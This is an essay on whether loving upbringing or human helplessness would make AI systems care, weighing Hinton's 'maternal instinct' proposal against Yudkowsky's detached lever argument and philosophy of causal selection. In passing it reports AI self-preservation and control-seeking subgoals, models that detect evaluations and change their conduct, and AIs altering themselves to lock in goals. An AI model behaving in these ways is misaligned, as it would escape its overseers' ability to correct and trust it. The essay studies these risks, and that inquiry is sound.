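# Mistaking triggers for causes: would the cues that make humans care make AI systems care?

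## The expectation that kind treatment makes a kind AI

Loving parents tend to raise kind children, and many people expect that an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose developers "raise" it lovingly will turn out kind as well. A related expectation is that the helplessness of humans might move a very capable AI to protect them, as a crying child moves most adults to help. Both expectations matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that humans would endorse, because if either were right, decent treatment would be an easy safety measure.

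This expectation assumes that what makes a child kind would also make an AI system kind. That is wrong if kind treatment works only through something that humans have and the AI lacks. A child raised in a loving home already has a human brain, with whatever evolved capacities it has for attaching to parents, reading faces and picking up norms. Nearly every child has these capacities, so people don't think to mention them when explaining why one child grew up kinder than another. They credit upbringing, which varies from child to child. (Parents also pass on genes, so even in humans upbringing may get more credit than it deserves.) An AI system might have none of these capacities, or it might have something different that does a similar job. We can't tell which by observing human families.

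Aeon's *Raising Good Robots* (2017) likens creating robots capable of moral reasoning to parenting, but warns that AI will probably be quite unlike us and might not reason as we do. That difference weakens the comparison more than it may seem to. Parents can get by without a theory of how children acquire a conscience because children resemble their parents, so what worked on one generation will mostly work on the next.

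### Care, cues and machinery

"Care" here means being moved to protect or help another for that other's sake. A nurse who checks on a patient only because the supervisor is watching does not care in this sense, even if the patient never notices. Like the patient, experimenters who study AI cannot see motives, so they measure behaviour, such as how much a model gives away or whom it spares. A moral disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in a morally relevant way, such as helping, when certain circumstances arise. People keep their dispositions while asleep or alone, so one kind act is weak evidence of a kind character.

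A formative cue is treatment during development that shapes later character, such as years of loving parenting. A momentary cue is something that prompts care immediately, such as a cry from the next room. Both kinds need responding machinery, which is whatever inside a human, an animal or an AI turns the cue into a response. In a human mother this machinery includes hormones and neural circuits, and in an AI system it would have to be some arrangement of learned numbers.

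Parenting shapes character only if the child changes in the right direction under the parent's treatment. A cry can bring help only by setting off a tendency the listener already has. An AI system could meet either condition without the other, so evidence that a model reacts to a described victim is not yet evidence that gentle treatment would improve its character.

### How developers train a language model

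Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, mostly written by humans. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, describes this as training with the simple goal of predicting the next few words in a piece of text. The resulting network, called the base model, has no settled role and will continue a sermon as a sermon and a threatening letter as a threatening letter.

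Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. Developers usually train it to imitate example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or actions, and human raters, another model or an automatic check scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers or actions more likely.

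Kind treatment has no obvious place in training an AI system. During pretraining, the network processes text, some of which describes good and bad treatment, but nobody treats the network itself well or badly. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number used to update the network's weights, and it only loosely resembles a parent's praise. After release, the weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation, so a user's politeness is a momentary cue that does not change the model lastingly unless the company later trains on the exchange. A proposal to raise an AI lovingly can be tested only once it specifies the texts, examples and scores to be used in training.

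Some cues that make humans care might also work on an AI, even if nobody deliberately built the mechanism for it. The most serious reason to think so is the inheritance claim, which says that language models pick up human prosocial tendencies from human text. Human writing records how people respond to love, cruelty and crying children, and a network that learns to predict this writing may acquire part of the pattern.

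### AI as the mother

The best-known proposal to borrow from human care comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern neural networks. He made it in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton predicted that any smart AI that acts on its own will soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that humans who try to dominate an AI much smarter than themselves will fail. The only case he found of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He said of such an AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," and concluded that companies should give their models "maternal instincts".

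Geoffrey Hinton returned to the idea in spring 2026, when he told a Toronto conference that AI must care more about us than about itself, as reported in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He added that only such systems could protect people from rogue AIs. In October 2026 he repeated the argument at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands, and told *The Telegraph* that without AI that really cares about us "we're toast", as quoted in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

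Hinton wants developers to build protective instincts into AI. He does not say that a sufficiently intelligent system will start to feel protective when faced with helpless humans. In Toronto he spoke of training AI to develop maternal instincts, and ABC Color's report of his Starmus appearance, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), likens the AI to a mother *programada* (programmed) to look after a helpless baby. He also thinks that today's systems lack these instincts. In an interview covered by Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not our well-being. Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, reports him saying that almost nobody is working on this problem. The problem would not exist if human helplessness were enough to make AI systems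 care.

Telling an AI system that it is a mother changes its behaviour only if the system already has some tendency connected with the idea of motherhood. This point gets lost in retellings such as BetaKit's headline, which has Hinton saying that we must "convince" AI that it is our mother and so suggests that the task is persuasion. In Hinton's comparison, the baby triggers the mother's instinct, but evolution gave her that instinct, and engineers would have to give the AI something similar. He has said little about how they would do this, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

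### The objection from biology

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to the comparison because maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers do not have, as Boran (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. The biology is not much in doubt. *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* describes a common neural network that regulates maternal behaviour across mammals, and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy told National Geographic (2018) that pregnancy hormones prime a mother to respond to her infant, whose cues then draw out her care step by step. Henry Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, takes a similar view of emotion in general, arguing that affect in living things belongs to evolved biological systems, so giving robots something like it is not straightforward.

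The objection's strength depends on its target, and it is strong against the everyday inference. If the sight of an infant affects a mother through hormones and brain circuits, and a computer has neither, then her response gives no reason to expect a similar response from the computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made the point more generally in his "detached lever" argument, which does not depend on motherhood or hormones.

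The objection is weaker against Hinton, who already grants that the instinct is absent and wants someone to create it. To show that nobody could, Thagard would need the further premise that only biological parts can produce it, and a list of the parts found in mothers does not establish that. An artificial pump can move blood without heart muscle, and care may or may not be similar. The inheritance claim is a bet that at least the behavioural side of care can arise in other materials. The objection does make Hinton's position less reassuring, because his one example of a stronger party serving a weaker one depends on mechanisms that engineers cannot yet specify. The example shows that such an arrangement is possible in mammals but leaves open how to reproduce it.

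Boran's column raises a separate worry, more about durability than biology: machines can at best simulate caring, and a simulation does not guarantee future behaviour once incentives change. Hinton gave a partial answer in Las Vegas, saying that most of these caring AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. He has a point, since an agent that really wants people to live has a reason to avoid becoming one that doesn't. But the argument assumes an AI that already cares, and it doesn't cover changes the AI does not choose, such as further training by a developer with other priorities. By October 2026 Hinton himself seems to have treated the matter as open. EconoTimes, relying on the news agency EFE, reports that he asked whether developers could instil a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to modify its own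 code.

Other critics object to wanting AI mothers, which is a separate question from whether a cue that moves a human mother would move a machine. Boran calls the maternal metaphor sexist for treating self-sacrifice as natural to women, and notes that researchers have criticised the concept of a maternal instinct as a myth that fits real caregiving poorly. According to Boran, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency.

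### Humans as the parents

Gopnik reverses the roles in a presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science, with humans as the caregivers and AI as the child. This makes her column the closest thing in this literature to a worked-out version of the everyday inference. She begins with two problems with the obvious plan of training a computer to recognise and serve human goals. First, people often do not know their own goals or have contradictory ones, such as wanting both to write and to scroll. Second, a truly intelligent system should be able to notice that the world has changed and revise its values, so designers cannot fix its goals permanently.

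Gopnik observes that parents have always had this problem. They have to raise intelligent, autonomous beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers manage this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected space to experiment. She adds that care differs from the contract-like arrangement described in most theories of morality, where independent parties trade off their interests. A father with a helpless infant extends his own interests to include the child's. Gopnik concludes that if intelligent and autonomous artificial agents ever emerge, humans will owe them care and will have to teach them to set goals for themselves.

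People still discuss the idea. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarises an article by the writer Brian Christian in an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Gopnik co-edited. The article traces how alignment research has moved from simple reward mechanisms toward care-like relationships, and discusses what machine caregiving can and cannot do.

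Gopnik's column is persuasive about what alignment should aim at, but it has a gap as a method. She credits the success of child-rearing to sophisticated abilities in both children and caregivers, including "theory of mind" (working out what others think and want) and "intuitive pedagogy" (an untaught grasp of teaching and learning). Caregivers therefore work with a learner whose mind evolved alongside their own. The same nurture may have a different effect, or none, on a system with different abilities. Gopnik does not claim otherwise; she says only that thinking about human relationships might help. Her account is also awkward for safety engineers, because good parents accept that a grown child may reject their values. Parents can usually take that risk because the child is still human and lives among other humans.

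### Three questions for the evidence

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to cues that move people, and it is easy to read too much into the results. Suppose a model gives more money when a plea describes one named child than when the plea cites statistics about thousands of children. That result would still leave at least three separate questions.

1. Does the AI respond to the cue? An experimenter can vary the cue, hold everything else fixed and compare what the model does. This is the easiest question to answer, and a positive answer establishes a difference in behaviour.
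2. By what machinery does it respond? The model may give more because its training text is full of charity appeals that succeed in this way. Raters in post-training may have preferred warm replies. Or the network may represent the child's welfare and choose its action for the sake of it, which would come closest to care. The donation could look the same in every case.
3. Would the response last in new circumstances? A model that gives generously in a one-page test may behave differently after further training, or in the middle of a long task whose goal conflicts with the child's interest. It may also behave differently when it detects no test. Fabbretti cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and adjust their conduct.

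For safety, the most important question is whether the caring response lasts, and someone who knew the answer might not need to know the mechanism behind it. But nobody can test a system in every circumstance beforehand, so predictions about untested cases have to rest on some account of what produces the response. With human parents, people have always relied on shared biology in place of such an account.

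## The detached lever argument, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the detached lever argument in a short 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. He begins with the plot of an old science fiction show that he never saw but heard about from someone at a convention. The heroes' ship has to pick its way through crowded asteroid belts, while the evil aliens' ships can dematerialise and fly straight through. Eventually the heroes capture an alien ship. The captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides that it makes the ship dematerialise, prises it off and takes it back to his own ship, which can dematerialise from then on.

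A real lever would do nothing if it were moved to another machine without the machinery it operated. Yudkowsky's first target was programming AI with "semantic networks", lists of statements such as "apple is-a fruit". When a person reads the word "apple", the brain supplies what apples look like, how they taste and how to pick one up. A program that stores the word has no such knowledge to connect it to. He then turned to the proposal of making an AI kind by giving it kind and occasionally strict parents. In his comparison, loving treatment is also a lever, and it works on children because the machinery that responds to it evolved through natural selection over millions of years.

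### The argument written out

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Kind upbringing affects human character.
2. It does so through machinery that evolution built into nearly every human child.
3. Observers overlook this machinery, because they cannot see it and it hardly varies from child to child.
4. An AI lacks such machinery unless something builds it.
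5. So the fact that kind upbringing tends to produce kind humans gives, by itself, no reason to expect the same result in an AI.

The claim is only that upbringing has some effect on character. The size of that effect is a question for behavioural genetics. Yudkowsky himself notes that abused children are much more likely than others to abuse their own children, but that many of them still grow up to be upstanding adults.

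He supports the claim that the effect runs through evolved machinery by inviting readers to try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. His more serious example is creole languages. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages end up speaking a true language with a full grammar, which they cannot simply have copied from the adults around them. Linguists dispute how much of a creole the children invent, but it is fairly safe to say that what children take from their surroundings depends on the mental machinery they already have.

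The lizard example doesn't show what machinery kindness requires. A lizard would fail at college because it lacks language and general intelligence, but an advanced AI may have plenty of both. The example is a problem for people who hope to raise a kind AI only if kindness also requires something more specific, such as a wish for company or approval. A commenter on *nature less than nurture for ais*, a post that takes the other side, gives a reason to think it does. The commenter argues that children learn to play well together mostly because they want to, and that this wish comes from a play drive in the brain, since in most cultures no adult makes them play. Some children, including psychopathic and very introverted ones, do not learn this skill in the usual way. If a bright child can fail to learn an ordinary social skill because they lack the right motive, then intelligence and a good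 home are not enough.

People notice what varies and overlook what doesn't, a habit that philosophers of causation have studied closely. This habit explains why the mistake is tempting, but the argument's conclusion would follow without it. Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how many of Hanson's old colleagues had made the mistake. He thought they gave data structures suggestive names for convenience, without believing that the name "fruit" taught a program about fruit. He granted that some researchers had been confused in this way at times, but not that it had slowed progress by more than a factor of two. Even if Hanson is right about the programmers, the reasoning about upbringing would still stand.

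### Fur coats and multiplication

Yudkowsky thinks an AI will lack the machinery, partly because a conditional response takes more design than an unconditional one. An animal that always has a thick coat needs a way to make fur. An animal that grows the coat only in cold weather also needs a sensor for cold and a connection from the sensor to the fur. Someone who moves this animal to a cold place and sees a coat appear may credit the cold, although the animal's genes have to specify more than those of a permanently furry one.

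By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only when kind parents raise it needs whatever produces kindness, as well as parts that recognise kind parenting and switch the kindness on. Yudkowsky concludes that developers who cannot build an unconditionally kind AI certainly cannot build the conditional version. If they could build the unconditional one, they would have little need for kind parents to raise it.

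One reader objected that an organism that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902, but not 6 by 13, probably needs more complicated instructions than one that can do all three. Another reader replied that this is true of algorithms generally, since a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that makes exceptions for certain pairs. So a condition adds complexity when it controls a special-purpose part, like fur, but when the behaviour comes from a general rule, the exceptions add complexity.

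Language models look more like multiplication here. A base model matches the tone of the text it continues, without developers having to add a mechanism for detecting friendliness. Developers then work hard in post-training to make the assistant civil whatever the user's tone. The behaviour was conditional first and had to be made unconditional, the reverse of what the fur coat would lead one to expect.

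Parents, however, rely on kindness having a lasting effect. They expect a child raised kindly to stay kind among unkind people, whereas matching the tone of a conversation does not lastingly change a model. Humans also don't always treat others as they were treated, since some people who were abused as children become decent parents. A general ability to imitate would make an AI somewhat sensitive to kindness, but not in the way humans are.

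### Whether someone must program the response

Humans who suffer low status or lose something they feel entitled to may come to hate those responsible. Yudkowsky's boldest premise is that in an AI, such resentment "would have to be explicitly programmed". He asked whether programmers were really going to write it line by line.

Yudkowsky wrote this years before today's language models existed, and it is false of them. A network that learns to predict text also learns to translate, flatter and compose angry letters, though none of its code is about these tasks. Even at the time, the wording was too strong. One reader pointed out that code can, and generally will, produce behaviour that nobody wrote into it, and took Yudkowsky to mean only that we should not count on that behaviour being what we want. Another defended him, saying his point was that we have no reason to expect humanlike drives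 to appear spontaneously.

Yudkowsky now describes AI differently. He and Nate Soares write of AIs that are "grown rather than crafted" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

That is why the fourth premise above includes the words "unless something builds it". The builder could be a programmer, natural selection or a training process. The amended premise is much easier to defend but less useful for ruling a response out. If programmers wrote every response by hand, an inspector could read the code, find no routine for grudges and conclude that the system had none. Reading a trained network's code can't rule grudges out, because any machinery for them would be in the weights. Human text is an obvious possible source of such machinery, and the inheritance claim is that some of it came from there.

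The same change weakens another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that simply maximises the number of paperclips in its future. He says it would remain a paperclip maximiser even with loving parents. That is true only because the example fixes the AI's goal before the parents arrive. Training can change whatever goals a network has, so a finished maximiser is a poor guide to a system that developers are still training.

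### Hanson's question about the environment

Hanson accepted that treating an AI program like a human child would not be enough to make it turn out like one. He asked whether Yudkowsky would also accept that the state of a "grown" AI depends on the environment that "raised" it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that an AI's design determines how it depends on its environment, and that a heap of sand in the same nursery would stay a heap of sand. He suggested avoiding the fallacy by saying that the grown AI will depend on how its programmers made the young AI depend on its surroundings.

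The proviso still holds if one replaces "programmed" with "trained". Suppose developers train two networks on the same collection of letters from loving parents. One learns to distinguish the letters from advertisements, and the other learns to predict the next word. Only the second will be able to write a loving letter, though both were trained on the same letters.

Hanson's point has nevertheless become more important since 2008. Developers of language models use fairly general learning algorithms, and a good deal of the difference between models comes from the data and the scoring. The environment has therefore become one of the main things developers can control, but they cannot assume that it will shape a network the way it would shape a child.

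*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes using this control. It criticises adding a corrective value system after a model has learned most of what it knows, and calls for building in human values from early in training. As an analogy, it describes raising a model much like a child, with an education that follows a curated order and is tied to experiences and a sense of self.

The lever argument does not refute this proposal, because the proposal would change the data that the weights are learned from. First attempts at pretraining with human feedback have also been encouraging. The argument only removes the support that the proposal seems to get from the comparison with children. Starting with simple stories may suit children because of how their brains mature. Researchers can find out whether the same order helps a network only by training networks.

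### Instincts plus life experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has turned the argument into a research programme. He studies a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work and would learn in the way the human brain does. In his account, more than nine-tenths of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives that reward some outcomes and punish others. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would supply the drives by writing a reward function, the rule that determines what counts as reward.

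Byrnes proposes, in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified, that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. Life experience alone is not enough. His extreme example is a rock raised in a loving family, but he also points to people who occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee at home from birth. Even when they do so with love and gentle firmness, he observes, these stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

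Wolves raised by people are better evidence than human families, because their innate machinery differs from ours while their upbringing is roughly the same. Dogs descend from wolves, and generations of breeding changed what a similar upbringing produces. The wolf stories are anecdotes, though, and good care probably does make a wolf less dangerous than it would otherwise be. They show that a loving upbringing is not always enough by itself, but they are weak evidence of how an artificial learner would respond.

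Byrnes thinks childhood could matter, although he starts from a simple model in which it hardly does. In that model, a brain-like AGI's childhood has little effect because the AGI would keep learning after its release, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents worked hard to instil. But people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in Romanian orphanages did terrible damage. An AGI might also take irreversible steps early on, or alter itself to lock in its early desires.

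He thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if the AGI had the right instincts, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical. He makes a rough estimate, which he says is uncertain, that computers might run brain-like learning 1,000 times faster than a brain does, fitting twenty years of experience into about a week. Thousands of hours of live conversation with a human family would then take up most of the training time, and teams that skipped the family would pull ahead. He wonders whether an AGI could learn most of what it needs by watching high-speed videos of people, labeled to show which characters deserve admiration, but says he does not know if that would work.

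### Installing the instincts first

David Jilk and three colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2017. They argued that reasoning about an AI by analogy with people is appropriate if engineers build it by imitating the essential computations of human cognition. They emphasized the basic drives that make humans seek each other's company. Engineers would work out the human social instincts and install them before raising the AI in a loving family. This is consistent with the lever argument because it copies the engine (the instincts) as well as the lever (the upbringing), and Byrnes carefully distinguishes it from the naive proposal.

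Jilk later made the case on his own in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. People have raised children for millennia and studied their development for a century, so they know far more about how a child acquires morals than about how an alien kind of mind might. He calls this a "devil you know" strategy. He also concedes that nobody could know what goals such an AI would end up with, just as parents can't know this about their children.

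One reader asked why the AI would respond to its upbringing like a well-behaved human child, which is Yudkowsky's objection. Jilk would have to answer that the AI's architecture would be similar enough to ours, but he does not explain how to make it so. Byrnes replied that the next step is to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into source code, and that this is still an open problem.

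Jilk's argument works only if approximate likeness to human minds is good enough, and he gives little reason to think it is. Another reader argued that a mind could be very close to human minds, relative to the range of possible minds, and still be as deranged as some psychiatric patients. A human laboratory can get rid of a deranged colleague, but an AI that thinks millions of times faster would be harder to contain.

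Even a good copy might not keep its motives. Jilk and one of his co-authors, the psychologist Seth Herd, worked on this problem in a project described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research*. They planned to run a neural network model of human decision-making in a very simple environment and watch for two kinds of change as it learned: motivational drift, in which the motives themselves shift, and representational drift, in which the system's concepts shift. With representational drift, a drive to protect people might stay just as strong while what the system counts as a person changes.

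In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes later considered what might go wrong if the copying succeeded. He wants to build in two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you. He would leave out their hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. Sympathy Reward alone worries him, because a powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would restrain such an AI, since it leads humans to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want.

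Sympathy also needs a way to pick out whose feelings count. Byrnes thinks humans have innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, which reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria. An AGI that sorted the world differently could end up indifferent to people, or so concerned for teddy bears that it spent resources on them. He also went back and forth for a long time on whether human honesty depends on some small chance of getting caught, which a vastly more capable AI would not face. Human instincts have always operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, so he warns against assuming that the same drives will produce the same behaviour in an AGI. Including the human drives therefore strengthens the inference from human families to AI, but does not complete it.

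### A defeated inference

If all the premises are true, the example of human families gives us no reason to expect a kindly raised AI to be kind. But the AI could still turn out to be kind, and kind treatment could still affect it.

The argument applies to cruelty as much as to kindness. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved to return hatred for hatred as well as kindness for kindness, and an AI would need machinery for either. Anyone who stops inferring that an AI raised with love will be loving should also stop inferring that one treated harshly will be vengeful, unless there is evidence that training has produced something like a grudge.

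Yudkowsky often claims more than this. In 2008 he wrote that you can't create a kindly AI by giving it nice parents. He and Soares say in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, also from the online material for their book, that "a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule" will not instil human morality in an AI. Both statements predict how an AI will turn out, so they need a further premise about what training does put into it.

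Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts their surroundings happen to mention. They guess that doing so is a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. They add that if an AI did acquire some wish for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would probably distort the result. In their view, humane behaviour during training is weak evidence of what an AI would do once it had the power to reshape the world. Each of these claims could be true, but they are about how artificial networks learn, and the lever story doesn't support them.

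Hanson took up the stronger position in September 2025, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to the book. In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that you can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want later, in other circumstances. He objected that this proves too much, since it would apply equally to our descendants, whose wants will also change under selection and culture. He also thought past training probably allows some predictions. In the comments, one of the book's authors compared a good future to a working engine, in that random changes to the blueprint will ruin it but informed changes might not.

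Another commenter thought Hanson had misread the claim, which was only that nobody can reliably predict the details. Hanson answered that if developers could predict the broad features of an AI's values, they could make AIs with broad features they liked. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks developers can predict nothing about the values training produces, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who think values that are only broadly right can still lead to disaster. Either way, the evidence would have to come from what training does to AI systems, because evidence from families is only about humans.

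## Causes and background conditions

A match needs both oxygen and someone to strike it, but people who explain why it lit mention only the striking. Oxygen is a background condition, a factor that an effect needs but that people do not usually name as its cause. If the detached lever argument is right, loving parents are like the striking, and the evolved machinery in a child's brain is like the oxygen.

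John Stuart Mill thought that we have no scientific basis for choosing one of an event's conditions as its cause. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), he complained of "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions" the one we call the cause. Most philosophers have agreed with him. David Lewis, who wrote an influential modern theory of causation, said he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination", by which he meant the principles we use to single out one cause from the others.

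The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied that the choice is too predictable to be capricious. Lawyers, historians and ordinary people nearly all refuse to blame a fire on oxygen, and nearly all accept a short circuit or a dropped cigarette. Hart and Honoré thought that people pick abnormal factors over normal ones as causes, and free, deliberate actions over everything else. But they noted that if a fire breaks out in a laboratory or factory that takes special precautions to keep oxygen out, it is sensible to say that oxygen caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that "abnormal" is so vague that this theory may differ from Mill's only in words. That seems harsh, since Hart and Honoré's theory can explain the factory case and Mill's can't. But they leave open what counts as normal, and for whom.

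### A match in Mackie's definition

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) begins with a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit would not have started the fire without flammable material nearby, and the fire could have started in other ways. Mackie concluded that what we call a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. He called this an INUS condition, after the initials.

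Let A be striking a match, and let X be every other condition needed for striking to light it, such as oxygen, a dry match head and no strong wind. A is insufficient, because striking a wet match doesn't light it. A is a necessary part of the combination AX, because the match doesn't light under X alone. AX is sufficient to light the match but unnecessary, because a candle flame could also light it. If Y stands for all the other ways of lighting the match, the match lights if and only if AX or Y holds.

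According to Mackie, when someone says that striking a match lit it, they usually imply that the match was struck, that the other conditions it needed to light were in place, and that no alternative cause, such as a candle, was at work. But the speaker doesn't have to know what those other conditions are. People lit fires for thousands of years before anyone knew about oxygen. Mackie calls such claims "gappy" and thinks the gaps explain how people can learn about causes from quite modest observation. The gaps cause no problems as long as the unknown conditions stay in place.

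Oxygen is an INUS condition too, since a struck match won't burn without it and oxygen won't light a match by itself. So the definition alone doesn't explain why people call the striking the cause. Mackie explains this with the "causal field", the range of cases in which someone is looking for a difference. When people ask what lit a match, the field is usually that match's history in ordinary air. Oxygen was there all along, so it can't explain why the match lit at one moment and not at others.

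The answer to a causal question can change with the field. "What causes influenza?" may mean "Why do some humans get it and others not?", and the answer is a virus. It may also mean "Among people exposed to the virus, why do only some fall ill?", and then the virus cannot be the answer because everyone in the field was exposed to it. Mackie adds that someone looking for the cause of influenza in humans may ignore evidence that a proposed cause fails to produce it in rats. He is right, but for the same reason nobody can use the claim about humans to predict what will happen to a rat.

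### Counting cases

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick turned this idea into a formula. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, propose that people compare how often an effect occurs with a factor and without it, within the set of cases they have in mind. They call this set the focal set, and the comparison a contrast:

ΔP = P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

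People call the factor a cause if the contrast is noticeably above zero, and think it prevents the effect if the contrast is noticeably below zero.

Suppose the focal set is 100 dry matches in a kitchen. Someone strikes 50 of them and 45 light, while none of the other 50 do. The contrast for striking is 45/50 − 0/50, or 0.9. The contrast for oxygen can't be calculated, because oxygen surrounds all 100 matches and there are no cases without it to compare. Cheng and Novick call a constant factor an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases that the person knows about, and irrelevant if it makes no difference in any set. Oxygen is therefore an enabling condition for anyone who knows enough chemistry to think of cases where it affects fire, while the colour of the kitchen table is irrelevant.

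Now suppose a laboratory machine strikes a hundred matches in sealed jars, fifty full of air and fifty with the air pumped out. If 45 of the matches in air burn and none of the others do, oxygen has a contrast of 0.9. We can't calculate a contrast for striking, because every match was struck. The chemistry is the same as in the kitchen, but oxygen is now the cause and striking is a background condition.

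Cheng and Novick tested the general idea in a 1990 experiment on how people explain someone's reaction to something. Earlier researchers had usually given participants three kinds of fact. For the question of why Ralph tripped over Joan's feet while dancing, these would be whether other people trip over Joan's feet, whether Ralph trips over other partners' feet, and whether he has tripped over Joan's before. Participants' answers often seemed biased, for example toward blaming the person. Cheng and Novick suspected that participants were assuming facts they hadn't been given, such as whether other people trip over other partners. So they kept the usual three facts the same from problem to problem, varied the remaining ones, and told participants all of them. For each of the four patterns they tested, explanations changed with the added facts as the contrasts predicted, and the bias toward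 blaming the person did not appear.

A later experiment, closer to the case of oxygen, changed whether participants saw the same factor as an enabling condition by changing the focal set. Participants had the same schooling in both contexts, so they can't simply have been repeating what teachers had told them about causes and conditions.

When people compare children's upbringings, a child's brain is a background condition, like the oxygen in the kitchen, because it is present in nearly every case they have in mind.

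### Rules and useful advice

Norms, as well as frequency, affect what people judge to be a cause. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee describe a well-known experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both groups regularly do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The eighteen undergraduates who read this story tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Frequency doesn't explain their answers, because both groups usually took pens and the assistant's pen would have been just as useful to the receptionist. Eighteen people is a small sample, but many later studies have found the same effect of norms.

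Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe (2009) suggested that people single out the factor that would be best to change. On this view, the obvious way to prevent another shortage is for professors to follow the rule. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* (November 2025) applies the idea to fires. Where dry leaves are common and lit matches are rare, a person who wants a fire should bring a match, while a person who wants to prevent one can remove either the match or the leaves. So the match is at least as good a target as the leaves, whether the person wants to start a fire or prevent one.

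Woodward also examines a formula by Thomas Icard and colleagues for how strongly people will rate a factor C as the cause. When the effect needs both C and another factor A, the formula reduces to:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) + P(A) × P(C)

The first part of the formula multiplies C's necessity by how often C is absent. C's necessity is 1 because the effect never occurs without it. The second part reflects how often C would be enough to produce the effect, which depends on how often A is present. If people strike matches 1% of the time and oxygen is present 99.9% of the time, striking scores almost 1 and oxygen scores about 0.01, though the flame needs both equally.

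The formula fits many experiments but not all. In one set of animations, two balls both had to get past blockers to knock a third ball through a gate. When both balls failed, the formula predicted that people would blame the ball that usually fails, but participants chose each ball about half the time.

Hitchcock and Knobe's idea gives a good reason to credit upbringing when the question is about children. Parents can change how they treat a child but can't choose whether the child has a human brain, so "be kind to your children" is useful advice even though it leaves out the brain. Developers of an AI system choose its network and training as well as how they treat it, so advice about treatment alone leaves out much of what they have to decide.

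### Stability

In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall objects to theories on which people's choice of cause depends on a comparison they make in their heads. When a brick breaks a window, people name the brick and ignore the absence of a wall in front of the glass, apparently without having any particular set of cases in mind for comparison. A theorist can always reply that people had such a set in mind without noticing. But if the theorist may choose the set to fit whatever people say, it is hard to see how the theory could be shown wrong.

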